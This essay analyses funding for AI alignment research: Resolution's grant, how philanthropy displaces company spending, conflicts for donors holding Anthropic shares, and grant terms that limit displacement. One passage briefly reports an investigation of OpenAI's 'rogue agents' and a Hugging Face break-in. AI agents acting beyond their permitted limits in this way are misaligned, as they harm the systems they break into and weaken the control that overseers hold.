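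Resolution, the new organisation that Geoffrey Irving leads, is the biggest test of this approach. Its $160 million grant consists of $108 million up front and $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution reports that the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, and that Coefficient Giving is its only funder so far. It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years of its launch. At that size, the whole grant comes to $2 million to $4 million per person, which leaves plenty for computing even if salaries are high.

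Resolution will spend most of its computing money on heavy use of existing AI models, which it wants to do much of the mathematics and coding, and on renting chips for small and medium-sized experiments. It plans no large training runs. Resolution's founders argue that theory is a good subject to automate because researchers can check an AI system's work with proofs as well as experiments. They also admit that AI systems make mistakes, some of which will be very hard to catch, and that automation may not work in time.

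Access to models that are on sale is easy to buy. Resolution is counting on strong security to get access to models that companies hold back. AI companies may refuse to share their best models with an independent group that has not invested heavily in protecting them, and one large organisation can spread that expense over many projects. Resolution's founders acknowledge that security may not be enough, because a company may need someone else's permission to share a model, as Anthropic needed in June 2026.

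The founders considered joining an AI company, which would have solved both the access and security problems, but they gave two reasons for staying out. The first was "We might need to yell", meaning that they could be louder from outside if they found only evidence that alignment is very hard. The second was that they thought safety research inside companies had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that urgent work on current systems would pull them in the same direction.

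Both reasons concern the value of the work much more than who is more productive. In the example, the founders accept less output per dollar in return for work that a company would be less likely to do or publish. Because companies spend so little on this kind of theory, displacement by companies should be low.

A grant that draws staff out of a company raises a different question, which is whether the company replaces them. Suppose a team that produces ten units a year leaves and produces five outside. If the company doesn't replace the team, the field loses five units. If the company replaces all of its work, the field gains five. When the company makes up a share r of the lost work, the change is

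5 − 10 × (1 − r)

and the move does good only if r is above 0.5. The share r and displacement d are not quite the same thing, but both are high when a company is determined to get a certain amount of work done whatever donors do. The situation that makes a grant to a company wasteful is therefore the one in which hiring its people away does the most good. If experienced people are scarce, though, a company may want to replace them and fail.

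Resolution's founders came mainly from elsewhere. Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. Others came from the institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, or from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses a branch of mathematics to study how models learn. So some of the loss fell on a government body and another charity. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that government institutes struggle to keep their staff. Hiring by well-funded charities is presumably part of the reason.

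Resolution's founders also expect to compete with other organisations for experienced researchers, and they don't plan to train people who need a lot of mentoring. They worry this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers, and they may give some of their money to other groups. They pay well above what nonprofits and universities offer, but they say they can't match the shares that AI companies give their staff.

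### Charity paid for with AI company shares

Shares in AI companies are about to become one of the largest sources of charitable money in the world, which makes it harder to separate the companies' money from philanthropy. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion on November 23, 2026. About half of its employees take part in a donation programme, in which the company matches each share they pledge with up to three more. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts the combined value of the fund and the programme at about $144 billion at that day's price. Anthropic's seven founders have also promised 80% of their own shares, worth another $112 billion at the listing price, but the company's filing describes these promises as voluntary and revocable.

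Nobody has said how much of this will go to alignment research. One percent of the $144 billion would be more than $1.4 billion, comparable to Coefficient Giving's whole AI safety budget for 2026. But the money will not arrive soon. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, the founders may have to wait until November, and Anthropic has announced no timetable for its fund.

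If new donors would otherwise have paid for half of the outside team's work, a grant to that team adds only 2.5 units, and a grant to the company is better if displacement is below 0.75. A donor who expects this could look for outside work that the new donors won't fund.

Donors who hold Anthropic shares have a financial reason not to fund criticism of the company. If a $1 million grant pays for a damaging report that lowers the share price by 1%, a donor with $1 billion in shares loses $10 million, ten times the size of the grant. Such a donor therefore has a private return, as the division rule defines it. Many of these donors will fund criticism anyway, and some took jobs at Anthropic because they worry about AI. Still, critics expect the new money to go more to technical research that is compatible with the companies' work than to campaigns to stop them.

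TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises another problem. Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in with two METR researchers. Redwood relies on Coefficient Giving, whose money has so far come mostly from Facebook shares. If future money comes from AI companies, a fall in their value would cut the budget for independent checks just when, TNW argues, those checks were most needed.

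The last step is doubtful, since AI shares could also fall because progress had slowed, which would reduce the danger. But the price can also move for reasons unrelated to progress or danger. The value of Anthropic's commitments fell by about $12 billion between the company's first day of trading and the following Monday. A fund that sold some of its shares early and held the proceeds in less volatile assets would be less exposed to such falls.

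Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient Giving is becoming "the Anthropic Foundation". The six days at OpenAI show how charitable money can fund work inside a company without paying the company anything. Berger says organisations like Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy. If he is right, the philanthropic money displaced little company spending, although OpenAI got a free investigation that it might otherwise have paid someone else to do less credibly.

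### Terms that could lower displacement

A donor who wants to pay a company can write conditions into the agreement. The most obvious condition is that the company must not cut its own spending, but this is almost useless when budgets grow quickly. Suppose a company spent $100 million on alignment last year and already plans to spend $300 million this year. It can accept a $10 million grant, spend $290 million of its own, and truthfully report that its own spending has nearly tripled, even though the grant added nothing to the planned total.

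Matching fails in the same way if the company can count spending it had already planned. A match has to apply to spending above an agreed baseline, and that baseline can be badly designed. The American tax credit for research in the 1980s rewarded spending above a company's average for the previous three years, so a company that spent more in one year raised its own baseline for the next three. For an AI company, a fixed share of research compute would be a better baseline than a sum of money, because the amount of compute in that share grows with the company. Anthropic has published such a share, but the company decides which projects count as safety.

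Paying for named extra posts looks more reliable because the donor can meet the people hired, but the company might have hired them anyway. If a team of 50 already planned to grow to 60 and the donor pays for five of the new posts, the team may still end the year with 60. The posts are more likely to be extra if the company employs nobody in that subject, or if managers turned down the same request before the donor appeared. Resolution's conditional $52 million, which depends partly on actual hiring, uses a similar idea outside a company.

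A donor could also pay a company to publish research that it would have done anyway. Suppose a company has studied how its model developed a bad habit during training but has no plans to release the results. The donor could pay for the staff time to write them up and remove trade secrets. The donation wouldn't fund any new research, but the results would not have been published without it.

For the same reason, it is better for a donor to pay for data or access than for effort. A donor who agrees a price for a set of checkpoints, or for the same four measurements of written reasoning from three rival companies, can check that they arrive. If a company charges $1 million for something that costs it $200,000 to supply, it can spend the other $800,000 on capabilities, but outside researchers still have data they could not get elsewhere.

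A donor that funds many projects could try to measure displacement by inviting companies to propose 20 projects, funding ten of them by lottery, and counting how many of the other ten go ahead without the donor's money. If six did, displacement would be about 0.6, though ten projects would give only a rough estimate. A company that understood the test could also hold back its unfunded projects to look needier.

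A company will accept these terms only if it wants the money enough. In 2017, $10 million was nearly a third of OpenAI's annual spending, and it came with a seat on the board. At Anthropic's current rate of spending, $10 million pays for a little over two hours of compute.
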